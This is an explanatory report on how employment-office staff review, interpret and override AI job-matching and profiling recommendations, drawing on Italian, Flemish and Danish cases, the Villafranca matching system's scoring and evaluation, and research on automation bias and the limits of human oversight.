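# Human Review, Explanation and Override of AI Job-Matching Recommendations in Public Employment Services

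## Job matching in public employment offices and the operator's part in it

A public employment service is the public body that registers jobseekers, advises them and connects them with employers. Many services also pay unemployment benefit and run training schemes. Only 38% of countries offer the full range, according to WAPES's *Public Employment Services urged to boost response to labour market shocks* (2026). The figure comes from a study of 78 services in 75 countries by WAPES, the services' world association, and two partner organisations. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Delivery of Public Employment Services*, Körtner and Bonoli (2021) count matching jobseekers to vacancies among these offices' original functions. They also call it time-consuming, which is one reason services have begun to use software for the first round of matching.

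The software ranks vacancies for a jobseeker, or jobseekers for a vacancy. The operator is the staff member who sees the ranking and acts on it; some sources use caseworker, counsellor or analyst instead. Working with ranked lists is only part of an operator's job. According to Regione Piemonte's user manual, *SILPWEB* (2026), job-centre operators in Piedmont, in north-west Italy, enter people's details and run a calculation that places each person in a statistical profile. The manual also describes how they validate adverts that employers have posted themselves, and close an advert when the selection is over or no candidate has the required characteristics.

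Suppose a woman who has lost a warehouse job comes in for a twenty-minute appointment. She has no car and cannot work nights. She has a forklift certificate, but it isn't recorded in her file. The operator opens the file and sees a ranked list of ten vacancies, each with a percentage. A shop job near her home is at the top. During the appointment, the operator has to decide which vacancies to discuss and whether to search for others.

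### From a file to a ranked list

The software starts from the jobseeker's profile (occupation, skills, experience, address, preferred hours) and the text of the vacancies. It then applies hard filters, which are yes-or-no conditions. They remove any vacancy that fails one of them, however well it fits otherwise. If a jobseeker's forklift certificate is missing from the file, the filters remove every job that requires one. The excluded pool consists of the vacancies or people that filters remove before the operator sees any results.

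Each remaining pair of person and job then gets a score. Some scores measure the similarity between a CV and an advert, but a high score of this kind does not mean that the employer will hire the person. Others estimate the likelihood of a successful match, which is how Körtner and Bonoli define the aim of predictive matching.

The scoring method also determines how much anyone can explain afterwards. VDAB, the public employment service of Flanders, developed a matching engine called Jobnet on neural networks, models that pass data through many layers of calculation. Pieterson (2025), in *Opportunities of AI within PES processes and services*, a study for the European network of these services, reports that Jobnet performed well against other solutions. Staff could hardly determine, however, which variables had produced a given match, and so they could not tell a jobseeker how to improve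 a CV either. VDAB dropped it. The replacement combines several small models, for instance one for location and one for skills, and gives each a weight in the total:

score = (skills weight × skills fit) + (location weight × location fit)

In this example with invented numbers, the weights determine which job ranks first. Skills count for 0.6 and location for 0.4, and fit runs from 0 to 1. A warehouse job across town, with a skills fit of 0.9 and a location fit of 0.4, scores 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70. The nearby shop job, with fits of 0.6 and 0.9, scores 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 and ranks first. If the weights change to 0.7 and 0.3, the warehouse job leads by 0.75 to 0.69, although nothing about the woman or the jobs has changed. If the service also hides matches that score below a threshold of 0.70, the shop job no longer appears.

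Products differ in what they let staff see and adjust. The usual division runs roughly as follows.

| Step | What the software does | What the operator can normally see and change |
|---|---|---|
| Profile and vacancy data | Reads the file and the advert | Sees both; can correct the file and sometimes the advert |
| Hard filters | Removes options that fail a condition | May see or adjust the conditions; rarely sees what they removed |
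| Scoring | Rates each remaining pair | Sees the total, sometimes its parts; seldom controls the weights |
| Ranking | Sorts by score | Sees the order; can choose from lower down |
| Threshold | Hides scores below a set level | Often cannot move it, and may not know where it lies |
| Display | Shows the list, with or without reasons | Sees all of it; can search outside it if time allows |

The operator therefore often has the most influence at the first step. Entering the forklift certificate and running the search again helps the woman more than any reordering of the list, but the operator has to think to ask about it, because nothing in the list shows that anything is missing.

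### Two directions of matching, and profiling

An operator can start from a person and look for vacancies, as in the woman's appointment, or start from an employer's vacancy and look for candidates. The same engine may do both. Jobnet did, and it could also find jobs similar to a given job and jobseekers similar to a given jobseeker. A jobseeker can see a poor list of vacancies and object to it, but the people left off a poor list of candidates are not present and will probably never learn that the vacancy existed.

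Profiling, a separate task from matching, predicts a jobseeker's chance of finding work, usually to decide how much support to offer. Körtner and Bonoli report that most profiling tools estimate the risk of long-term unemployment, and that the most common cut-off is twelve months. Estonia's tool, OTT, gives counsellors the probability that a person will move into work, the probability that they will later become unemployed again, and the ten factors that most affect these estimates. Neither probability is about a particular vacancy. A third task, targeting, predicts which support programme would help a person most.

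Researchers have studied how staff respond to profiling and targeting far more than how they respond to ranked vacancies, so much of the evidence on human review comes from profiling and targeting. This includes the most direct evidence on overrides, which concerns a Swedish profiling tool. The evidence applies to job matching up to a point, because the same staff consider a machine's estimate in the same short appointments and keep the final choice. Staff may also respond in ways that the people introducing a tool did not expect. Körtner and Bonoli describe a pilot in the Swiss canton of Fribourg in which caseworkers put more effort into the jobseekers whom a profiling tool had classed as easy to place, although the tool was supposed to free their time for the others. In Denmark, caseworkers collectively rejected a profiling tool because they disliked having to justify each departure from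 it.

The comparison with profiling tools is weaker when the output is a list. A profiling tool gives one result per person, so an operator who disagrees has a specific result to reject. An operator given ten ranked vacancies can mention only the fourth without having to record a disagreement. Errors are also harder to count. A service can check after a year whether a person found work as predicted, but it cannot easily find out what would have happened if someone had suggested a different vacancy. A profiling tool also gives everyone it assesses a score, whereas a list leaves some vacancies out.

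### What human review involves

A system has a human in the loop when a person stands between its output and the action that follows, even if that person approves everything. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labour Market Matching*, an OECD working paper, Broecke (2023) therefore pairs the policy aim of keeping a human in the loop with that of avoiding rubber-stamping. Broecke says that giving people a right to contest automated decisions can partly address rubber-stamping.

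An override is a recorded decision by the operator that departs from the recommendation, such as sending the woman to the vacancy in ninth place and noting the reason. Ignoring the list without recording it has the same effect on her but leaves the service no record to learn from. An explanation is information, shown with a recommendation, about why the system produced it. In the worked example, it could consist of the two parts of the sum, 0.54 for skills and 0.16 for location. These figures show how much each input raised or lowered the score, and specialists call them feature importance.

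Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after watching both make the same mistake. An operator may be prone to either, so the number of overrides alone is not enough to judge the quality of the review. Human control is meaningful only if the operator can notice a bad recommendation, has the power to change it, and does so in practice.

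The most common harm to a jobseeker from a poor ranking is probably that she never hears about a job she would have got, so she doesn't know to complain. If a vacancy ranks too high, she may waste time on an application, perhaps pay a bus fare, and lose some patience with the office. The harm can be more serious where refusing an offer affects her benefits. If the system has overlooked that she cannot work nights, and the operator trusts the ranking, a sensible refusal can look like unwillingness to work and lead to a sanction. Software is already used to help judge refusals of training, and Pieterson lists a Flemish tool for staff that assesses the reasons people give.

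### How common the tools are, and who sees them

Brioscú, Lauringson and colleagues found in *A new dawn for public employment services* that half of the public employment services in OECD countries were using AI by June 2024, most commonly to match jobseekers with vacancies, and that several had used it for a decade. In Europe, 63% of services report using AI for profiling or matching, according to the European Commission's *Trends in PES* (2026). This figure combines two tasks and covers a different group of countries, so comparing it with the OECD figure does not show that AI use has grown.

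By contrast, profiling is well ahead of matching in Pieterson's inventory, which covers 34 tools in 11 European services as of late 2023. The services considered profiling easier to start with because it needs few variables and its results stay with staff as one input among several. Matching has stricter requirements for data, privacy and transparency. Only two of the tools that the inventory classes as matching were in regular use. The difference from the OECD's finding may partly reflect the choice of countries and the definition of AI, since Pieterson left out the simplest kinds of analytics.

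A service can use AI for matching without showing an operator a ranking. In Flanders, Jobnet's successor, Talent API, serves both jobseekers and staff. Finland's Työmarkkinatori services match profiles to vacancies in both directions, and Pieterson names jobseekers as the users. France Travail, the French service, gives jobseekers an automatic analysis of their CVs and staff a score for each person's probability of finding work, neither of which ranks vacancies.

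Advice given directly to jobseekers does not always help them. Körtner and Bonoli cite an experiment by Belot, Kircher and Muller in which online suggestions of alternative occupations broadened people's search and brought them more interviews. They also cite a large evaluation of Bob Emploi, a French website that guides people towards promising sectors and areas. The evaluation found little change in how people searched and no effect on whether they found work.

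### Italy's SIISL and its affinity index

Italy has built job matching into a national platform, the *Sistema informativo per l'inclusione sociale e lavorativa* (SIISL). *Dal mercato del lavoro al mercato (dei dati) del lavoro* (Tullini, 2026) explains that the Ministry of Labour governs the platform and INPS, the national social security institute, runs it. It went online in September 2023 for people on a new welfare measure. Recipients of unemployment benefit joined in November 2024, and on 18 December 2024 the platform opened to all citizens and firms. Assolavoro (2024), the association of Italy's private employment agencies, notes that a ministerial decree of 21 November 2024 sets limits and safeguards for the platform's use of AI in matching.

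The platform attaches an "affinity index", a percentage, to each pairing of a CV and a vacancy. INPS's *SIISL* (2024), an official notice from April that year, describes a language-processing algorithm that uses 18 variables to measure how close the advert and the CV are in meaning. Users who click on the index see these variables grouped into broader dimensions such as training, experience, distance from home, skills and aspirations. According to the notice, the method uses no data on a person's health, social or economic situation, and the index is a guide that creates no ranking of merit and never excludes anyone.

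Jobseekers see the index and can sort and filter vacancies by it. They can also open every vacancy and express interest whatever the percentage, according to INPS's *FAQ SIISL 18 dicembre 2024* (2024). Before they learn any candidate's name, employers can filter CVs by area, qualifications, experience and skills, and can switch sorting by affinity on or off. The promise that nobody is excluded therefore holds only for the index itself. An employer's filters can exclude candidates, and a recruiter with several hundred CVs sorted by affinity may never reach the bottom. Private employment agencies also have access, but INPS's documents leave the starting date unclear. The April notice already lists them as viewers, while INPS's *SIISL al tuo fianco per il lavoro*, a later slide presentation, includes the index for agencies among releases planned for February 2025.

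None of these INPS documents lists job-centre staff among the people who see the index. The FAQ mentions job centres only as able to find suitable courses for people who must sign a service agreement. The slides plan to give job centres access so they can help with CVs and with the "activation pact" that some claimants have to complete. An operator sitting with a jobseeker could presumably read the percentage on the screen, but that would not amount to reviewing it. Profiling works differently, at least in Piedmont, where job-centre operators run the calculation themselves and can view every result. The INPS slides also schedule the handling of sanctions on unemployment benefit within SIISL. They do not connect sanctions to the index, though a claimant who sees both on one platform might reasonably wonder whether they are linked.

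In *Siisl*, Giubileo (2024), a sociologist of work who registered on the platform to try it out, found that the vacancies came mostly or entirely from private agencies and were easy to find elsewhere, and doubted that the index added much to what any job search engine already does. INPS counted 40,657 welfare recipients who were hired after activating their registration. Giubileo suspected that many of them had simply turned up later in employment records, in which case the figure is weak evidence of how well the platform matches people to jobs. Giubileo's main complaint was that matching needs people to pre-select candidates, check the adverts and mediate between employers and jobseekers. The essay called for pressure on employers to post their vacancies and for job-centre operators to help run and design the system. Italy has since acted on the first proposal. Tullini reports that, under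 a decree-law of 2025, employers who want public hiring incentives must publish the positions on SIISL. Matching tools intended for operators are found instead in smaller projects, such as the one at the job centre of Villafranca di Verona.

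## The case for keeping operators in control through the interface

The Villafranca project is based on dividing the work between software and operators. The software can compare a jobseeker with every employer in the area almost instantly, while the operator has met the person and knows things that are not in the file. If the screen shows the reasons for a ranking and lets the operator change it, the operator can correct the software's mistakes, and the software can suggest employers the operator would not have considered. Supporters of this approach therefore treat human control largely as a design problem, to be solved with clear explanations, adjustable settings and an override.

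The part of the argument about volume is hard to dispute. Kuznetsov, Melchiori and colleagues (2025), in *A Production-Ready Machine Learning System for Inclusive Employment*, describe the Villafranca system, which matches people with disabilities to companies. They estimate that staff working by hand can compare a candidate with five to ten companies an hour, so checking all 500 companies on file for one person would take 50 to 100 hours. In workshops, the developers learned that time pressure often makes staff miss possible matches. The software can score 500,000 candidate-company pairs in under ten minutes.

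### What operators can add

The claim that operators contribute something the software lacks needs more evidence, and the best figures come from profiling rather than job matching. *Predicting Re-Employment* (van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2023) compared three forecasts of whether 1,158 newly unemployed people in Germany would find work within six months. The forecasts came from caseworkers, the jobseekers themselves, and an algorithm that combines many decision trees trained on administrative records. The algorithm was right in 64.7% of cases, the jobseekers in 63.0% and the caseworkers in 59.7%, though the differences were not statistically significant.

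A less accurate forecast can still add information. The algorithm's forecast alone explained 8.4% of the variation in who found work. Adding the caseworkers' forecasts raised this to 10.2%, adding the jobseekers' forecasts instead raised it to 13.0%, and all three together reached 14.0%. The caseworkers therefore knew something that the records lacked, which the case for operator control depends on, but the jobseekers knew more. When van den Berg and colleagues turned the combination into a yes-or-no rule, it predicted a quick return to work only if the algorithm and the jobseeker both expected one, and the caseworker's forecast never changed the result. If the same holds for job matching, operators add much of their value by asking jobseekers questions, such as whether they have a forklift certificate.

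Some of what operators know never reaches the file. Petersen, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *We Would Never Write That Down*, studied a Danish job centre where caseworkers had to place people in one of two official categories, "ready to work" or "ready for activation measures". Among themselves, the caseworkers divided the second group into "light" cases, who might manage a part-time job with the right support, and "heavy" ones, for whom work seemed unrealistic. They used these labels to handle cases but did not record them, because they considered it wrong to put such judgements of character in a formal record. This supports the view that operators know more than the software can use, and it means that a feedback box will collect only part of that knowledge.

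In a theoretical paper, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) argue that a key factor in whether a person and a model do better together is how their errors relate. If the model tends to be too optimistic where the person is too pessimistic, and vice versa, the person can follow strategies that guarantee better decisions on average. Byun and Wilder add that in practice people routinely fail to obtain such gains, even from a useful model.

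One possible reason is double-counting. An operator who doubts a job because it is far away may take its low score as a further reason for doubt, even though the score is low partly because of the distance. In the model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people who make this mistake still always benefit from the AI's advice when it draws on mostly different information from their own. When the information overlaps to a moderate degree, a weak AI makes their decisions worse.

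Operators therefore need to know what the score already takes into account, but often they don't. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) cites research showing that in many settings people have no clear idea of which information an algorithm can and cannot use. This gap is probably the best argument for investing in the interface. For example, an operator who can see that the score uses straight-line distance knows to ask about buses.

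### How the Villafranca system works

Italian law requires all but the smallest employers to hire people with disabilities, with a 7% quota for firms with more than 50 employees. Medical commissions at INPS certify each person's disability and remaining capacity for work, and specify the kinds of work the person must not do. At the job centre, a case manager works with the jobseeker and an account manager deals with employers.

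The developers held workshops with the centre's coordinator and staff, and interviewed specialists from the local labour integration service. Participants then reviewed screen mock-ups, draft explanations and sample matches, which led to changes in what the system explains and what users can control. Jobseekers had much less influence. Kuznetsov and colleagues acknowledge that the input came mainly from employment professionals, and that direct feedback from jobseekers with disabilities and from employers could make the system more inclusive. The German results suggest this gap is serious, because jobseekers there had more to add than caseworkers.

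The system combines four factors into one score:

score = (0.35 × compatibility) + (0.25 × distance) + (0.20 × readiness) + (0.15 × company factors)

Compatibility is how well the job's requirements fit what the person can do. The distance factor is the straight-line distance from the person's home to the company. Readiness, which the developers also call the attitude score, is a number given to each jobseeker that supposedly predicts success at work. Company factors reward firms with a good record of including people with disabilities. Staff helped set the weights for the first three factors. The four weights add up to 95%, and the developers do not explain the other 5%.

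The exclusions work through the compatibility factor. In a follow-up paper, *Privacy-preserving federated learning for multi-regional disability employment matching*, Kuznetsov, Melchiori and colleagues (2026) explain that the software compares the text of a person's exclusions with the description of the company. It measures how many words the two texts share and gives more weight to rare words. Because it compares only wording, the software can penalise a haulage firm that needs someone at a desk, and it can overlook a dangerous job if the company's description uses different words from the exclusions.

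Operators can use a side panel to set the minimum readiness, maximum distance (5 to 50 km) and minimum compatibility. The list then shows each recommended company's name, score, sector, distance, number of employees, certification status and whether it allows remote work. Charts and maps show which factors contribute most to the scores and how changing a threshold would alter the recommendations. Operators can override a recommendation and give feedback. The design also calls for a decision log that records the inputs, settings, recommendations, overrides and feedback.

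The explanations may be less specific than they look. According to the follow-up paper, the feature importance figures come from the trained LightGBM model. Standard figures from this type of model show which inputs matter across all predictions, so they may not explain why one company came first for one person. The two papers also leave unclear how the trained model and the weighted formula combine to produce the score on the screen.

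### An invented case

The following case is invented, and so are all its numbers except the four weights. Paolo is 45 and used to work in accounts. He has a back injury, his certificate rules out heavy lifting, and he doesn't drive. His readiness score is 0.8. The other factors also run from 0 to 1, and the value for distance falls steadily from 1 at his home to 0 at 40 km away. The operator has set a maximum distance of 25 km and a minimum of 0.5 for both compatibility and readiness.

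| Company | Compatibility | Distance | Company factors | Score | Place with a 25 km limit | Place with a 30 km limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing works | 0.6 | 4 km (0.9) | 0.8 | 0.715 | First | First |
| Accounting firm | 0.9 | 20 km (0.5) | 0.6 | 0.690 | Second | Second |
| Insurance call centre | 0.8 | 28 km (0.3) | 1.0 | 0.665 | Not shown | Third |
| Furniture wholesaler | 0.2 | 4 km (0.9) | 0.8 | Not ranked | Not shown | Not shown |

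The printing works scores 0.715, the sum of 0.21 for compatibility, 0.225 for distance, 0.16 for readiness and 0.12 for company factors. At first the operator sees only the printing works and the accounting firm. Paolo says he would be glad to work from home, so she raises the distance limit to 30 km. The call centre then appears third, and the list shows that it allows remote work.

The operator also knows that the printing works is across the motorway and that no bus gets there in time for the morning shift. She overrides the ranking and puts Paolo forward for the call centre. The log now holds the original list, the new distance limit, her choice and her written reason. As the designers intend, the software found an employer she might not have thought of, and she corrected a mistake caused by measuring distance in a straight line.

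The furniture wholesaler is looking for an invoice clerk, a job that Paolo could do. But its company description is about moving heavy furniture, which resembles the wording of his exclusion. This lowers the compatibility value to 0.2, below the minimum, so the software removes the company before the ranking. If the software had assessed the clerk's job itself and given it a compatibility of 0.9, the wholesaler would have scored 0.82 and come first. The operator never sees the wholesaler, so she cannot override the software's decision. Lowering the minimum compatibility to 0.2 would bring the wholesaler back in last place, with a score of 0.575, but it would also bring back jobs that do involve lifting, and nothing on the screen gives her a reason to try it. The developers' requirements include explaining exclusions, but the details they list for the results screen concern only the recommended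 companies.

Paolo's readiness score is the same for every company, so it adds 0.16 to each total and cannot affect their order. If the score were 0.4, every total would fall by 0.08 and the printing works would still come first, but Paolo would be below the minimum for readiness and might get no recommendations. A score for someone's attitude to work is also close to the kind of judgement that the Danish caseworkers refused to put on file.

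### What the 90.1% score measures

The main result is an F1 score of 90.1%, which combines the best model's precision and recall. Its precision, the share of recommended pairs that are suitable, was 82.1%, and its recall, the share of suitable pairs that the model recommends, was 99.9%.

The developers generated about 500,000 pairs of candidates and companies rather than using real placements, and labelled them with their own formula, which weighted compatibility at 40%, readiness at 30%, distance at 20% and company factors at 10%. Pairs that scored above 0.6 could be labelled "suitable", with some randomness added. The F1 score therefore mainly measures how well the model recovered its designers' formula, a circularity that Kuznetsov and colleagues acknowledge in the follow-up. They also tried moving the 0.6 cut-off by 0.1 in each direction, which lowered F1 by only 0.02 to 0.03. This is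 somewhat reassuring about the choice of cut-off, but it doesn't measure whether an employer would hire the candidate.

The developers state in the 2025 paper that they used no personal data from real jobseekers. The follow-up describes its 1,000 candidate records as authentic in one place and synthetic in another. Its tests at "five employment centres" used the generated data, split by geography into five parts, to see whether centres could train a shared model without pooling their records.

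Even as a measure of fit to the formula, the F1 score of 90.1% is only slightly higher than the 88% or so that a program would get by recommending every pair. That baseline follows from the published precision, recall and accuracy (82.9%), which are consistent with one another only if about 78% of the test pairs were labelled "suitable". The same figures imply that the model approved nearly four out of five unsuitable pairs. The follow-up paper gives the share of suitable pairs as 17%, which does not fit these results.

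A better measure of ranking quality is the chance that a randomly chosen suitable pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unsuitable one. For this model it was about 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. The developers attribute the modest figure to the randomness they deliberately added to the labels.

They also defend the high rate of approval, arguing that missing a suitable job does more harm than suggesting a poor one because counsellors can filter out the poor suggestions. This is reasonable for people whom employers often overlook, but it makes the system depend on careful review. If only 17% of real pairs were suitable and the model made errors at the same rates, about four in five of the pairs it approved would be unsuitable. The ranking and thresholds would remove some of these, and the operator would have to catch the rest.

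### What the developers tested with staff

Employment advisers tried the system in demonstration sessions and judged its usability, recommendations and fit with their work. They liked the automated matching but insisted that human judgement should still guide final hiring decisions. The developers also asked professionals whether the suggestions and their order made sense, and compared the system's recommendations with matches that experts had made by hand. Kuznetsov and colleagues do not report how often the recommendations agreed with the experts' matches, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

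The developers did not test whether operators override the right recommendations. They also did not compare operators who saw explanations with operators who didn't, which is the kind of test needed to find out whether explanations help. They have no data on placements either. The gains in their paper are all projections, with the placement rate rising from 35% to 45% and job retention and candidates' satisfaction each rising by 15 percentage points.

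The follow-up, published in February 2026, describes a pilot that was just beginning at partner job centres. Kuznetsov and colleagues expect the pilot to show whether the model predicts real placements, and they plan to collect counsellors' views on the system and its usability. Until those results appear, the Villafranca project is evidence that developers can build an interface with all the usual controls and that staff in one area found it promising, but not that the controls work.

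### What five minutes leaves for review

The developers report that the system cuts the time for each candidate from 30 to 60 minutes to under 5, but elsewhere in the same paper they give the new time as 8 to 15 minutes. Neither figure appears to come from timing staff at work with real jobseekers, and the follow-up leaves both to be confirmed in the pilot.

An operator with five minutes to review a list of ten companies would have 30 seconds for each, and even at the published precision about two of the ten would be unsuitable. Thirty seconds is enough to notice that a job is too far away, but not to look up a bus timetable, ring an employer about lifting, or ask the jobseeker about anything missing from the file. Fifteen minutes would allow a minute and a half for each company, which still leaves little time for a phone call. In the German study, first meetings between caseworkers and jobseekers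 averaged about 50 minutes, although they covered much more than a list of jobs.

The effect on review depends on how the job centre uses the time it saves. If operators spend it talking to jobseekers, the software could improve their judgement, because they would learn more that the score does not include. The developers assume in their projections that centres will see more people instead. A medium-sized centre, for example, would go from 50 candidates a week to 80, which with the same staff means 37.5% less time for each person across all of the centre's work. This is a much smaller cut than the one from an hour to five minutes, presumably because interviews, paperwork and follow-up still take time, but it would leave operators less time to find a reason to disagree with the list.

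### Whether overrides retrain the model

Kuznetsov and colleagues say that operators' feedback on overrides improves future performance, but they describe no process by which an override changes the weights or the trained model. They trained the model on generated data and list learning from real placement results as future work. In the invented case, the system would again rank the printing works first the next day for a neighbour of Paolo's who has no car.

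Automatically retraining the software on overrides would also have problems. An override shows that an operator disagreed with the software, but not which of them was right, because the outcome of a rejected match usually stays unknown. Operators may also leave out their real reasons, as the Danish caseworkers did. Mistakes like the one with the furniture wholesaler would produce no overrides, so a model that learned only from overrides would keep making them.

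The log could still be useful without retraining. If ten operators write that no bus reaches the printing works, a manager can ask the developers to replace straight-line distance with travel time. Someone at the job centre would have to read the log regularly and have the authority to get the system changed, but the developers' plans do not give anyone that job.

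## The case against relying on the operator's final say

Under the Villafranca plans, the operator makes the final decision on every match. Some critics of such arrangements argue that people cannot reliably catch a machine's mistakes, so a required check gives false comfort and leaves staff to take the blame. One could also argue that operators' changes make decisions worse, or that the power to question a recommendation should belong to the jobseeker. Depending on the objection, the remedy is to test the tool and its reviewers before adoption, give staff less discretion, or give jobseekers more control. Most of the critics write about profiling, courts or child protection rather than job matching.

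### A check that people may be unable to carry out

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen insist that staff keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green finds the restrictions on solely automated decisions the weakest, because a person already makes the final decision in most high-stakes uses, and an agency can avoid the rules by adding someone who approves everything. The documents that require meaningful input never define it, but they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the tool, understand how it works and consider all relevant information.

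In Green's reading of the research, people rarely judge an algorithm's advice well. They accept bad advice and reject good advice, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. Green traces part of the difficulty to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "ironies of automation" in 1983. Agencies adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then ask those staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making a prediction from scratch.

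This applies only partly to job matching, where the software's main advantage may be speed rather than better judgement. An operator who knows that no bus reaches the printing works can correct the ranking without being a better forecaster than the model.

Ruschemeier and Hondrich (2024) argue that the law divides decisions into fully automated ones and human ones, and relies on the human to make a decision fair and sound. Automation bias undermines this reliance, because software can largely determine a decision that a person formally makes. *The Problem of the Automation Bias in the Public Sector* (Ruschemeier, 2023) uses job-placement suggestions as an example. The risk rises where staff routinely make many similar decisions, and widespread use of such systems increases the number of people affected.

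As a remedy, a poster from Ruschemeier and Hondrich's research project, the University of Hagen's *Automation Bias als Rechtsproblem*, proposes a minimum standard for human oversight, which is that the reviewer can verify the output. Whether the reviewer can do so depends on how hard the system is to check, how able the reviewer is to check it, and the working conditions. Strength in one of these cannot make up for weakness in another. Paolo's operator, for example, could be an expert with an hour to spare and still be unable to verify the removal of the furniture wholesaler, because the screen never shows it.

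### When people could adjust a forecast

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested whether people improve a recommendation when they are free to change it. The 292 participants, just over half of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich, forecast how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. Each participant read 20 profiles of nine facts each, such as favourite subject and family background, and earned more for accurate forecasts.

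Before each set of five profiles, participants chose between recommendations from a statistical model and from another person. Sele and Chugunova selected the recommendations so that the two sources never differed by more than two percentiles, and they told participants that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. For 108 participants, the recommendation automatically became the forecast. The other 184 could change it first, and 40% of the time they received recommendations from the source they had not chosen.

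Letting participants change the recommendations made the forecasts slightly worse. The average error was 17.4 percentiles without adjustments and 18.0 with them. Participants changed 63% of the recommendations, so they were not simply rubber-stamping them, but they were less likely to change the least accurate ones. They adjusted 60% of the least accurate quarter, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, and 64% of the rest. When they did adjust, they moved the least accurate recommendations by 9.6 percentiles on average and the others by 11.3. They also made smaller corrections to the model's recommendations than to nearly identical ones from a person, which Sele and Chugunova interpret as automation bias.

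People still liked having the final say. They chose the model 66% of the time when they could not change its recommendation and about 73% of the time when they could, and those who could change it were more confident in their forecasts. An agency that adds a human reviewer could therefore make people more willing to accept a tool and more confident in its results, while making the decisions less accurate.

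The loss of 0.6 of a percentile is small, though, and the task gave reviewers little chance to help. They saw only the facts the model had used, and nobody told them during the experiment whether their changes were right. Large errors often occurred when a student had done unusually well or badly for their profile, which no reviewer could have known from the profile alone. The German forecasting study found that a caseworker who has met the jobseeker is in a better position. The experiment is therefore most relevant to an operator who reviews a list from the file without speaking to the jobseeker.

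Staff in real employment offices may also change far less than these participants did. Official Polish statistics cited in *Algorithmic Tools in Public Employment Services* (Scott, Wang and colleagues, 2022) show that staff accepted the profile assigned by an algorithm, in use from 2014 to 2019, in 99.4% of cases. The figure does not measure how many profiles were wrong, but staff who regularly formed their own view would very likely have disagreed with more of them.

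### Who takes the blame

Green argues that requiring ineffective human review does harm of its own, because it reassures legislators and the public about a tool they might otherwise reject and shifts responsibility from the managers and vendors behind the tool to the staff who use it. The Austrian employment service, for example, praised its profiling algorithm as objective and precise, but answered public concern by calling it only a "second opinion" that staff would review. Scott and colleagues report a worry that the algorithm's assessment would in practice become the first opinion, since some offices allowed only ten minutes per appointment.

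Green's clearest example of misplaced blame comes from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief later blamed sloppy investigative work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Something similar could happen on a smaller scale in Paolo's case. If he complained that nobody had told him about the invoice clerk's job, the decision log would show that an operator had reviewed the list, changed the distance limit and overridden the top result. A manager reading the log might conclude that the operator had been careless, although she had never seen the wholesaler's vacancy.

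Green therefore wants agencies to justify a tool before they adopt it. An agency would have to explain in writing why the decision is suitable for an algorithm, and show that the tool is accurate, fair and transparent enough for what is at stake. It would also need evidence that people can oversee the tool and that using it improves their decisions. Green suggests testing this in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, and monitoring overrides once the tool is in use. The agency would publish its justification and could adopt the tool only with public or democratic approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments cannot use without the council's consent.

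Such a test would be fairly simple for the Villafranca system. The developers could plant known mistakes among the recommendations, such as a job that involves heavy lifting for someone who cannot do it, and count how many of these mistakes operators catch with and without the explanations. The test would not require placement data.

Defenders of operator control can accept such tests and still think Green is too pessimistic about people. Green mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff had been able to override many of the tool's errors. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, looked for automation bias in three Dutch experiments, one with civil servants. They found no evidence that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's.

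When people see a recommendation can also affect their judgement. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants in simulated criminal cases, with support from a supposed AI system. Incorrect support affected their judgements, particularly when they saw it before making up their own minds. A job centre could ask operators to note a few suitable kinds of work before the list appears, but this would take some of the time that the software is meant to save.

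Green agrees that asking for a preliminary decision can help, but doubts that training and design could solve the whole problem. Green adds that even if reviewers were reliable, too little responsibility would fall on those who chose the tool. A better screen would not address this, but an agency could partly do so by making a named manager responsible for the tool's errors, including those that operators miss.

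### The argument for narrowing discretion

If operators often override recommendations they should have followed, one response is to let them override fewer. The argument starts from the principle that two jobseekers with the same skills and needs should get the same help whichever operator they see. Discretion allows an operator's habits and prejudices to affect the result. Green provides some of the best evidence for this argument, though without proposing a general reduction in discretion. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently override recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

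The argument depends on how the tool compares with operators in the cases where they disagree, not on its overall accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a profiling tool makes 100 yes-or-no forecasts and gets 65 right, and that an operator reverses 20 of them. If the tool was right in 12 of those 20 cases, the operator overturns 12 correct forecasts and corrects eight wrong ones, so the total falls to 61. If the tool was right in only eight, the total rises to 69. An operator who is less accurate than the tool overall can therefore still improve the results if most of the forecasts they reverse are wrong. People who want to narrow discretion doubt that operators can tell which forecasts are wrong.

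An agency could allow overrides only for certain reasons, such as a relevant fact that is missing from the file. It could also require a written justification and a supervisor's approval, as some US agencies do, or leave routine decisions to the software. Green would accept decisions made mainly by an algorithm where the tool is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, and warns that too much human involvement in such cases could make the results worse.

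Job matching does not clearly meet either condition. Finding suitable work for Paolo requires much discretion, and nobody has yet shown that the Villafranca model predicts real placements. Green recommends leaving a decision entirely to people when it requires much discretion and the tool is unproven. However, Green's scheme is meant for high-stakes decisions, and a suggestion Paolo can ignore has much lower stakes than a benefit sanction.

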